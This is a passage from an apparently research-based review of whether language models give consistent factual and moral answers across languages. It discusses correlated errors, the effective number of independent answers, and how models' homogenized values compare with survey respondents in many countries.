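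Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, studied factual questions that models answer better in one language (the source language) than in others. They sampled ten answers per language, averaged them, and estimated that on 90 to 95% of questions the answers in other languages scattered around the source-language answer. This is the pattern to expect if the model knows the fact but is less sure of it in other languages. If the model could access the fact only in the source language, its answers in other languages should be unrelated guesses.

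This result suggests that the model has one central answer, which it gives with varying confidence in different languages. That is good for anyone who wants a model to know the same things in every language, but it gives a tester less reason to count agreement among five languages as five independent confirmations. Piratla and colleagues measured how much responses varied around the model's own answer in the source language, which may be wrong. Their study also covers facts rather than verdicts, in languages that are well represented in training text.

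One of the paper's examples shows how misleading a small spread can be. The organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992. With the usual sampling randomness, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dates averaging 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. At temperature zero, it gave 1986 every time.

### The effective number of independent answers

Statisticians summarise such dependence in one figure. If *N* answers have equally variable errors and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N* times the variance of a single answer. With independent answers it would be 1/*N* times. The number of independent answers that would do equally well is therefore

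*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of independent answers equals *N*, the number collected, when the correlation *r* between them is 0, and it equals 1 when *r* is 1. It can never exceed 1/*r*, however many answers the tester collects. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studied repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent attempts.

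In the five-language example, the correlation between any two languages' errors equals *c*. The five answers are worth 3.6 independent ones when *c* is 0.1, 1.7 when it is 0.5, and 1.2 when it is 0.8. These figures somewhat overstate how much a unanimous verdict should raise confidence. When *c* is 0.1, the formula for independent witnesses gives about 95% confidence for 3.6 agreeing answers, but the table gives 87%. They differ because the effective number describes how well answers do on average, while repetition is most common in unanimous verdicts.

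Several research teams have measured correlations of this kind. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which copies of a small model bet on answers to questions about common misconceptions. Across four model families, the errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone, and using forty copies made no clear difference. Post-training seems to contribute to the correlation. In one family, training on preferred answers raised it from 0.56 to 0.80.

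Using models from different developers helps, but less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between their four model families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about real events and found correlations from 0.74 to 0.82. At the mean of 0.77, three such models provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

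Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this definition, two forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, because both forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. Some of the 0.77 correlation must therefore come from events that nobody could have predicted.

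Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. The more accurate the models, the more often their errors matched. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy and accounts for how confident they were.

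The pattern may be even stronger on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%.

These studies concern copies of one model or different models, usually answering in one language, and none compares languages. A single model's errors in five languages might be less correlated than the errors of copies that all read the same text, but only a direct measurement can show by how much.

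### Measurements within one model

*FirmCORE* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to what is needed. The study gave 17 models the profiles of 2,805 pairs of companies, in Chinese and in English translation, and asked whether each pair had an opportunity to collaborate. If so, the models also had to give its strength, its type, and which company would supply the other. Each pair had 31 possible answers, and human annotators had supplied the correct one.

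Qwen3.6-Max gave the same answer in both languages for 79.6% of the pairs. The shared answer was right in 54.6% of all pairs and wrong in 25.0%. The model was right about 60% of the time in a single language and about 69% of the time when the two languages matched, so agreement did raise confidence. But if its errors had been independent and spread evenly over the other 30 answers, two wrong answers would hardly ever have matched, and a match would have been right more than 98% of the time.

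For the three models that did best on this task, the published figures imply a correlation of 0.78 to 0.79 between being right in Chinese and being right in English. If every pair among five languages were correlated that strongly, the five answers would count as only 1.2 independent answers. Across all 17 models, the correlation ranges from 0.19 to 0.79, and several of the lowest values come from small models that were rarely right in either language.

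Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, which compares English with Chinese and with Spanish on science, exam and commonsense questions. Of 11,401 cases in which six models gave the same answer in both languages, only 225, or 2%, were wrong. Agreement therefore raised confidence to 98%, from about 92% for an answer in a single language. However, the comparison leaves out questions answered correctly in fewer than two of the study's seven languages, which would include any that a model gets wrong in every language.

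Much of the difference between 69% and 98% comes from how hard the questions were, and moral questions could resemble either case. Judging whether two firms should work together is closer to moral judgment than solving a physics problem is, because people disagree about it. Two annotators working separately gave the same complete answer for only 69% of the pairs, so some of the "errors" that a model repeated in both languages may have been defensible.

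Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model's written reasoning could help identify matching answers that were wrong. They ranked the matching cases by how similar the reasoning steps were in the two languages. The least similar quarter contained 44% of the shared errors, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But most of the difference disappeared when they compared questions of similar difficulty. Dissimilar reasoning seems to indicate hard questions, on which shared errors are common, rather than the errors themselves.

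If different languages brought much independent information, pooling answers across them should beat pooling repeated answers in one language. The evidence is mixed. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025), a vote over eleven languages got 90.8% of maths problems right, compared with 88.0% for repeated answers in English, though some languages lowered the score. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) found that voting did not keep improving as languages were added, and that voting across randomly chosen languages did worse than repeating or rewording the question. A language the model handles poorly can spoil a vote even if its errors are independent, so these results don't directly measure how correlated the errors are, but they give no sign that eleven languages amount to eleven independent sources.

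### How much agreement should one expect anyway?

Errors in two languages may be correlated only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the yes/no questions in a test are easy and a model always gets them right, while it gets each hard one right 40% of the time, independently in each language. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If its accuracy were 70% on every question, its answers in two languages would be expected to match 58% of the time. The expected match rate here is 76%, and the difference comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions.

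Two models may look alike because the same questions are hard for both. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to earlier work, including studies by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. When they reanalysed model answers with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

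Jo and colleagues also show why the correction can go too far. The method has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost uncorrelated, because the method treated every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can make any pattern of agreement look independent. Whether agreement is excessive therefore depends on the baseline, models and questions the analyst chooses.

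The difficulty is acute for cross-lingual tests because all the answers come from one model, just as all the answers in that narrow analysis came from one developer. Consider two imaginary models. The first, from the table with *c* at 0.8, repeats a central verdict on 80% of questions, is right on 70% of those, and answers the rest independently in each language with 70% accuracy. The second answers 80% of questions correctly in every language and handles the rest as the first does. If half of the right answers in each group are "yes", the two models produce unanimous verdicts and every kind of split at the same rates, with unanimity 83% of the time. Yet a unanimous verdict is right 71% of the time from the first model and 99.9% of the time from the second.

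The tester cannot tell these models apart using only their verdicts, no matter how many questions the models answer. A short answer key could distinguish them, because on twenty questions asked in a single language, the first model would get about 14 right and the second about 19.

Berti-Equille (2026) found something similar with real systems in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, which pooled thirteen AI agents built on five underlying models. On one exam, the largest group, six agents built on the same model, was also the least accurate. Standard methods for judging reliability without an answer key score agents higher for agreeing, and ranked weak groups of this kind as the most reliable. Counting such a group as roughly one vote helped when it was weaker than the other agents but hurt when it was the strongest, and Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell the two cases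 apart without known answers. Using twenty known answers to pick the best agent beat every voting method on three of the four benchmarks.

Twenty known answers are easy to get for an exam. For moral questions, a tester could use obvious cases, like the one about the injured stranger, but those are probably easy for the model too. Its accuracy on them is a poor guide to how often it repeats the same mistaken verdict across languages on questions as contested as the one about the neglectful parent.

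## Do current models give the same moral verdicts in every language?

Researchers can measure how often a model's verdicts change with the language without knowing which verdicts are correct. They have done so for everyday dilemmas, survey questions and referendums. The results range from near-perfect agreement to contradictions on half of the questions for one model.

Early work often used trolley problems, in which someone will die whatever the decision-maker does. An online platform had already asked people from some 230 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare in such dilemmas. In a study first released in 2024, Jin and colleagues gave language models similar dilemmas in many languages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the models' judgments aligned well with some languages and poorly with others. Later studies have used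 newer models and more ordinary dilemmas.

### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid and colleagues tested 13 publicly downloadable models on four collections of moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They machine-translated three of the collections, two from English and one from Chinese. The fourth, UniMoral, contains dilemmas and judgments from speakers of each language.

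The models often gave different verdicts in different languages. On the English-origin questions, English verdicts were closest to Spanish ones but still differed from them in 18% of cases. English and Chinese verdicts differed in 21%. On the Chinese-origin questions, English and Chinese verdicts were the closest pair but still differed in 18% of cases.

Some of these differences may come from translation. Farid and colleagues checked for this with software that compares the meanings of texts, and it rated translations of the same scenario as similar. This check should catch a translation that no longer tells the same story, but it could easily miss a small change that reverses the right answer.

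The team also used UniMoral to measure how well a model's verdicts matched those of native speakers. They scored this with weighted F1, which is 1 if the model matches the majority of speakers on every dilemma and about 0.5 if it chooses by coin toss. The average score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

The Hindi figure is hard to interpret, because a model could do better by guessing. Two of the 13 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, scored about as well in Hindi as in English. The other eleven scored 0.35 or less in Hindi. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.90 in both English and Arabic but 0.34 in Hindi. Scores this low look more like a technical failure than a different moral outlook. A model could get them by always picking the less popular option, or because the scoring program couldn't parse its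 replies. In an example the team published from another dataset, the Hindi reply contained no readable verdict. The UniMoral dilemmas also come from different communities, so they may be harder in some languages than in others. The gap between 0.75 and 0.32 is good evidence that most of these models are unreliable in Hindi, but it doesn't measure how far their values are from those of Hindi speakers.

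The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model rate how much each of Qwen3.5-27B's explanations drew on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, came first in five of the six languages, with 38% to 56% of the total weight. In Hindi, deontology came first with 38%. An expert independently rated 40 of the explanations and gave similar scores. However, in some prompts in all six languages, the researchers had told the model to reason as a utilitarian or to apply duties and rules, which may have produced part of the similarity.

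Similar reasoning can still lead to opposite verdicts. In the team's published example, someone stops exercising with a trainer who is taking a break because she has overworked herself. In English, the model accepted the excuse because the trainer's overwork was a fair and relevant reason. In Arabic, it also considered her overwork but rejected the excuse because she could no longer train effectively.

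### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model that reads a dilemma in Chinese usually also reasons in Chinese before giving its verdict. Li and colleagues varied the two languages separately. They had nine models judge every dilemma in all four combinations of English or Chinese text and English or Chinese reasoning. They used 847 dilemmas from the English-language forum and 1,048 that they had adapted from a Chinese collection.

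On the forum dilemmas, the share of narrators that a model condemned shifted by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the language of the reasoning changed, and by 3.5 points when the language of the story changed. The shifts were almost the same on the Chinese dilemmas, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

These figures are overall rates of condemnation, which can hide many individual changes. If a model condemns ten narrators it had excused and excuses ten it had condemned, the rate stays the same although twenty verdicts have changed. When Li and colleagues counted changed verdicts instead, the language of the story and the language of the reasoning mattered about equally on the forum dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, four of the nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, changed considerably more verdicts when the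 language of the story changed than when the language of the reasoning did. The language of the reasoning seems to push verdicts in a common direction, while the language of the story changes them in both directions. A cross-lingual agreement test counts matching verdicts, so it will pick up both effects.

Changing the reasoning language shifted the condemnation rate of Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, by more than 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate shifted by less than 3 points in either language.

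Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly considerations such as care, loyalty and family authority predicted each model's verdicts. The order of importance barely changed between conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but the models' severity did change. A change in severity alone would reverse verdicts only in borderline cases, just as moving an exam's pass mark changes the results only for borderline essays. If this is what happens in Chinese, ratings from 1 to 10 will show a small, consistent shift, while some yes-or-no answers will contradict those given in other languages.

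It isn't clear why reasoning in Chinese made models more lenient. Their reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Telling a model to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect but didn't remove it. People who reason in a foreign language also shift their moral judgments, often towards leniency, so the models may have picked up this pattern from people.

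The factor of two was slightly larger when the team repeated the experiment with Google Translate. Some models ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among those that mostly followed it, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell but was still 1.6. The study covers only one pair of languages, so it cannot show whether the result is specific to Chinese or whether any language other than English would produce a similar effect.

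Research on other languages gives only indirect evidence. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that increased how often three small models reasoned in the language of the question by an average of 62 percentage points. Their scores on a benchmark of culturally adapted moral questions rose by only 3.7 points. The method also grounds the reasoning in moral theory, so even that gain may not come from the change of language.

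### Do larger and newer models agree more?

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) put questions from the European Values Study to more than thirty downloadable models. They used the survey's own human translations in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They also varied the order of the five possible answers and two details of formatting, which made 5,760 versions of each question.

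Llama-3.1-70B answered much more consistently after post-training. On the first ten questions, the post-trained model gave its most common answer 63% of the time across all those versions. Before post-training, the figure was 28%, not far above the 20% expected from random choice.

The effect of size was less clear. Among the finished Qwen2.5 models, this figure rose from 44% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 59% for the 72-billion-parameter one, across all 24 questions in the study. But when Labat and colleagues ignored the strength of agreement or disagreement, the figures were 69% and 73%, so the larger model was steadier mainly in how strongly it agreed or disagreed. The language of the question also influenced the 72-billion model's answers more than the 32-billion model's. Farid and colleagues also found mixed effects of size. Larger Qwen3.5 models did much better in Arabic and Hindi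 than smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in both languages than some smaller Gemma 4 models.

Some leading models are very consistent. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave models the government's official information on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and asked them to vote. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages 98% of the time. Mistral Large did so only 50% of the time, compared with the one time in eight expected if each vote were a coin toss.

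GPT-5.4's agreement across languages may come partly from having memorized the referendum results. Its votes in German matched the actual outcome of 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest. The prompts gave each referendum's title and date, so a model that had memorized the results could vote with the majority in every language. Such agreement would reflect recall rather than a stable view on policy.

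*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) includes the newest models in any of these tests. It covers eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1. The researchers wrote or collected up to 105 short stories about acts ranging from harmless to plainly wrong, and asked about them in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. For each story they calculated the share of a model's clear replies that took one side, such as calling the act wrong, as a score from 0 to 1. Changing the language moved this score by 0.10 on average, while changing the model within the same language moved it by 0.15. Scores also correlated more strongly for one model in two languages (0.88) than for two models in one language (0.81).

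A second opinion from a different model is therefore likely to be somewhat more independent than one from the same model in a different language. These correlations cannot be used directly in the formula for the effective number of independent answers, because they are between judgments and the formula requires correlations between errors. They are high partly because every model condemns the worst acts and accepts the harmless ones.

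Huang and colleagues removed that common part by subtracting the models' average judgment of each story in each language. This left each model's peculiarities, the points on which it differed from the others. GPT-6.1's peculiarities were mostly consistent across languages, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.97, while Qwen3.8-27B's correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.50. If one of GPT-6.1's peculiar judgments is mistaken, the error is likely to be shared across languages, so comparing its answers between them will not reveal it.

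### Matching verdicts behind different words

Huang and colleagues also found that a difference in grammar can look like a difference in verdict. An English speaker who doesn't agree may answer "Do you not agree?" with either yes or no. In Japanese, answering *hai* ("yes") to the same question normally means that the speaker does not agree. German and French each have a special word for contradicting a negative.

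The researchers classified each reply in two ways, by applying a fixed rule to the opening "yes" or "no" and by having another AI model judge what the whole sentence meant. The two classifications conflicted in 3% of replies to plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and in 31% of replies to negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The judgments in the full sentences stayed close to those the models gave when they could answer freely, so the problem was the rule for interpreting "yes".

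Plain questions cause a smaller problem. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language, so asking whether an act was wrong, instead of whether it was right, lowered the share of replies that condemned it by about 22 percentage points on average, roughly twice the effect of changing the language. Huang and colleagues cancelled this out by asking both questions and averaging the results. A tester who asks only whether refusing to support a parent is permissible could mistake a tendency to answer "no" for a moral view, and the strength of that tendency varies with the model and the language.

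Results also depend on how the test is run. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports that results on a values survey in three languages changed significantly depending on whether the models reasoned before answering and whether their words were sampled randomly.

Conversely, the verdict can stay the same while the user gets a different impression. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages in which users gave Claude a subjective task. Anthropic used Claude to record which of 339 values its replies expressed, then reduced these to four scales. The analysis adjusted for differences in the tasks, the topics and the values that users expressed.

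Claude's replies differed most between languages on two scales, one from warmth to rigour and the other from candour to getting the task done. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more encouragement and humour. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

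This is not evidence that Claude's verdicts differ. The users weren't asking matched questions, and the four scales account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. But it suggests that Claude's answers could differ in ways a yes/no test would miss. Claude might tell both a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker that they may stop supporting a neglectful parent, but sympathise with one and question the other's account of the neglect.

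### Which questions get the same answer?

Labat and colleagues tested all their models on ten questions, then put 14 more to the seven most consistent models. The table shows the four questions on which language made the least difference and the four on which it made the most. It counts each model's most common answer in each language, which gives 56 answers per question.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Models with one answer in all eight languages |
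|---|---|---|---|---|
| When jobs are scarce, men have more right to one than women | 0 | 0 | 56 | 7 of 7 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 55 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 55 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 |
| Some things in life matter more than protecting the environment | 0 | 2 | 54 | 5 of 7 |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 34 | 12 | 10 | 1 of 7 |
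| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 31 | 16 | 9 | 0 of 7 |
| Work should always come before spare time | 12 | 12 | 32 | 0 of 7 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 8 | 18 | 30 | 0 of 7 |

The models gave the same answers across languages on sex discrimination, same-sex parents and the environment, but their answers on work and family duty varied by language. On caring for an ill parent, Llama-3.1-70B answered "agree" in all eight languages, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered "agree" in three and "disagree" in five. When a model gave one answer in every language, the other models usually gave the same answer.

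Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain the pattern. Developers commonly train models to be harmless, and their instructions to raters often mention harm to social groups or the environment. Developers are less likely to have a policy on whether work should come before leisure. The team didn't test this explanation, and it also considers the possibility that training has only partly aligned the models' different languages with one another. The seven models are also older than most in the other studies here.

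The agreement may depend on which languages a tester includes. All eight in this study are European. In an informal test in March 2026, four models from the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 families scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. Scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower when the prompts were in Arabic, while scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. The test was small, and a score for a topic isn't a verdict on an act, but the results suggest that agreement about same-sex parents in Czech and Portuguese may not extend to Arabic. Agreement about equality between men and women appears in both tests.

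Agreement across languages depends on how clear-cut the case is as well as on the topic. Huang and colleagues divided their stories into acceptable acts, contested ones and violations. One model's judgments in two languages had a correlation of 0.79 on the acceptable acts, 0.70 on the contested ones and only 0.43 on the violations. The correlation was low for violations because the models condemned almost all of them in every language, which left very little variation to correlate.

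*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings across nine language communities and found no more divergence on stories about institutions than on control stories. This result goes against the plausible guess that verdicts would differ most on questions about institutions, since speakers of different languages live under different ones.

A tester should therefore expect agreement on acts that nearly everyone condemns or accepts, and on subjects such as sex discrimination that developers have probably trained models to treat carefully. Disagreement is more likely on contested cases, on work and family duty, and on sexual morality when the languages include Arabic. The differences between a model's answers in different languages may not match local opinion. Vicario and colleagues found that their model's answers varied with the language without preserving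 the moral differences between countries.

The question about the neglectful parent is contested and concerns family duty, so a three-to-two split like the invented one would not be surprising. But a strong recent model might well give the same answer in all five languages, since even GPT-6.1's unusual judgments stay the same across languages.

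## How can a view from one culture pass the test in every language?

A model might learn one community's view, that an adult may refuse to support a neglectful parent, and repeat it in all five languages. If speakers of those languages disagree about the question, the model's verdict is a homogenized judgment, meaning one that stays the same although the communities' views differ. It still gets a perfect score on a cross-lingual agreement test because the verdicts match.

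One culture's view could reach every language through the model's pre-training text, translations within that text, the ratings and principles that guide post-training, or the model's tendency to reason in English before replying. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

### From English text to an Arabic verdict

The people who wrote most of a model's pre-training text have the most influence on the model. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), English made up 93% of the training data of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. It is well established that English dominates, but developers disclose little about the data behind newer models, so outsiders can rarely check by how much and have to estimate. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had downloadable models generate random text without a prompt and identified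 the language of each passage. English was much more common in this output than in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The method assumes that a model's random output resembles its training data.

This matters more because a model's answers in Hindi may not reflect only the morals of Hindi speakers that it learned from Hindi text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* cites research suggesting that English shapes a model's internal representations more than any other language does, and the model may also use those representations when it answers in other languages.

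English text contains many views, however. People in Lagos, Delhi and Dallas all write in English, and they disagree about what children owe their parents. One view can dominate only if some of these writers contribute far more text than others, or if a later stage of training favours their opinions.

Text in other languages may carry the same view if it was translated from English. An Arabic translation of an American advice column adds Arabic text to the training data, but the advice is still American. Vicario and colleagues mention translated text as one thing that might stop a model from learning local values from local writing, but they didn't measure its effect. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

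Post-training could favour one group's opinions more directly. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, cite earlier research reporting that AI companies typically employ American workers to rate answers and that post-training is mostly in English. If those raters prefer advice that puts the adult's wellbeing before family duty, training makes such advice more likely, perhaps in Arabic as well. Written principles can have the same effect, since the people who choose and interpret them are also influenced by their own cultures. Researchers know a fair amount about who supplies these ratings and principles, but much less about how much they change verdicts in other languages.

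Making a model better at a language doesn't reliably undo any of this. Rystrøm and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of survey respondents in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those that were better at a language also came closer to the values of its speakers, but this pattern did not hold outside English for OpenAI's models.

Finally, a model may reason in English and translate only its reply. The journalist Kelsey Piper saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 do this in a few conversations (*Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, 2025). Li and colleagues found that changing the language of a model's reasoning changed how often it condemned people, so a model that always reasons in English has one less source of variation between languages. But Piper's observation covers a single model, and OpenAI doesn't publish its models' reasoning, so nobody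 outside the company can check whether its models do the same.

### Similar advice in six languages

Piper noticed the English reasoning while trying to explain a surprising result. Piper had written 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about their values. Some came straight from the survey and others were requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each language.

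Most of the answers were liberal and nearly the same in every language. The models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, or that men make better leaders. When a parent said they didn't "believe in" their son being gay, ChatGPT advised them to listen and be supportive, with little difference between English, Chinese and Arabic. All three models told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault.

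There were exceptions. When someone going to a protest asked how to reassure a worried sister, DeepSeek helped in English, but in Chinese it also tried to talk the person out of going. ChatGPT didn't do this in Chinese, so the cause was probably something specific to DeepSeek rather than the language.

Open questions produced more variation, and some of it looked cultural at first. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT began with good manners in Chinese and with tolerance and respect in English. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently chose tolerance and respect when asked in Chinese, which makes Chinese tradition a less likely explanation for the difference. Piper concluded that people are too quick to attribute random variation to culture.

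The experiment used 15 questions and three repetitions, which is enough to show a striking pattern but too few to measure it precisely. A judgment that is the same across languages also isn't necessarily homogenized, because the people who speak those languages may agree too. On some of Piper's questions, they clearly don't. One survey item states that society should treat people who dress or identify as the opposite sex like anyone else. The models often declined to give an opinion, but when they gave one, they typically agreed strongly, whereas only 12% of the people surveyed did.

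### Setting the models beside the people

Larger studies have made this comparison systematically. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 survey questions in eleven languages to ten models from American, European and Chinese companies. They paired each language with one country or region, such as Turkish with Turkey. Native speakers checked the translations.

In one version of the test only the language changed, and the prompt included an instruction to answer from the perspective of a human. Without that instruction the models sometimes answered as machines. GPT-4, for example, answered that leisure was not at all important because it didn't need any. In two other versions the instruction was to answer as, say, a Turkish person, with the prompt in Turkish in one version and in English in the other.

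The table gives average ratings of how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The figures for models combine all ten models and all three versions, so they include the prompts that asked for a local perspective.

| Country | Homosexuality: people | Homosexuality: models | Abortion: people | Abortion: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 9.03 | 9.98 | 7.64 | 6.59 |
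| Germany | 7.86 | 9.97 | 5.46 | 6.03 |
| Japan | 6.71 | 9.30 | 4.87 | 5.54 |
| United States | 6.50 | 9.93 | 5.07 | 5.76 |
| Brazil | 4.95 | 9.85 | 2.51 | 5.51 |
| India | 2.74 | 8.17 | 2.78 | 5.41 |
| Russia | 2.60 | 8.21 | 4.58 | 5.53 |
| China | 2.32 | 8.39 | 2.44 | 5.80 |
| Turkey | 2.08 | 7.87 | 2.57 | 5.28 |
| Iran | 1.60 | 7.75 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Egypt | not asked | 6.41 | 2.06 | 4.73 |

The models were more accepting of homosexuality than people were in all ten countries with survey data. They were also more accepting of abortion everywhere except the Netherlands. Their answers varied, often in the same direction as people's, but much less. Dutch and Egyptian respondents were 5.6 points apart on abortion, while the models' corresponding answers were 1.9 points apart.

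Suppose a tester counted any average above the midpoint of 5.5 as a verdict of "justifiable". On homosexuality, the models' averages are above 5.5 for all eleven countries, so every pair of countries matches and agreement is 100%. People's averages are above 5.5 in only four of the ten countries. On abortion, the models' averages are closer together but fall on both sides of the midpoint, so only 27 of 55 pairs match, or 49%. A homogenized view can therefore score badly if it lies near the midpoint.

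Another question needed no such conversion because it offered only two answers: protect the environment even if growth and jobs suffer, or put growth and jobs first. When only the language changed, the models chose the environment almost every time. In Egypt, Japan, Russia and the United States, more than half of the people surveyed chose growth and jobs.

The United States is on this list, so "English-centred" only roughly describes the models' outlook. The models were also far more accepting of homosexuality than the average American. Earlier research that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté review found that models were worst at representing Americans who were over 65, widowed or frequent churchgoers. The dominant view seems to be that of younger, more secular people in the English-speaking world, whose opinions overlap with those of many northern Europeans.

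The models were less uniform across the full set of World Values Survey questions in the study. Their answers varied almost as much between languages as people's answers did between countries. The coefficient of variation, which divides the spread of the averages by their mean, was 0.16 for the models and 0.21 for people. The gap was much larger on abortion, with 0.07 for the models and 0.45 for people.

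Changing only the language brought many of the models close to local opinion on religion. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), they rated religion 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese. People in Egypt averaged 1.03 and people in China averaged 3.25. DeepSeek instead rated religion less important in Arabic than in Chinese.

### What the comparison implies about the causes

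Rigouts Terryn and Bulté told the models to reply with a number and no explanation, so the models couldn't write out reasoning in English first. Models can therefore give homogenized answers without written English reasoning, although it may add to the effect in newer models.

Models from American, European and Chinese companies also had very similar value profiles, which makes it hard to attribute those profiles to any one company's principles or raters. The companies could still have arrived at similar profiles separately, by training on similar text or hiring raters with similar opinions.

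The amount of text or tuning in a language doesn't fully explain the pattern either. The models' answers usually came closest to those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, whatever the language of the prompt. Meta had tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet the model matched Dutch and Japanese respondents much better than Indian or Brazilian ones. If the model had learned each community's values from training in its language, one would expect the opposite. A simpler explanation is that the model has one set of default opinions, which happen to be common in the Netherlands. They fit Japan fairly well because Japanese respondents answered similarly to Germans.

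Models can also express opinions other than these defaults. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté correlated the models' answers to 23 questions with those of people in the target country. The average correlation was 0.47 when only the prompt's language indicated the country, and 0.57 when the prompt also asked for that country's perspective. Asking for the perspective in English gave 0.55. So the models had learned something about local values, but changing the language often wasn't enough to make their answers reflect it.

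The models' knowledge of these countries was sometimes crude. When Gemini was asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, its answer was to lead bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". These are an outsider's ideas, as one would expect if the models learned about the Netherlands and Russia partly from English descriptions.

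Some of the differences between countries in the survey data may come from the wording of the questions. In the World Values Survey, one English question is about "having casual sex", but the Arabic version is about sex outside marriage, and the German version is about fleeting relationships with frequently changing partners.

### Which differences disappear?

Vicario and colleagues covered far more countries but tested only GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. They measured how far apart each pair of countries was in people's moral ratings and in the model's, then looked at which distances differed.

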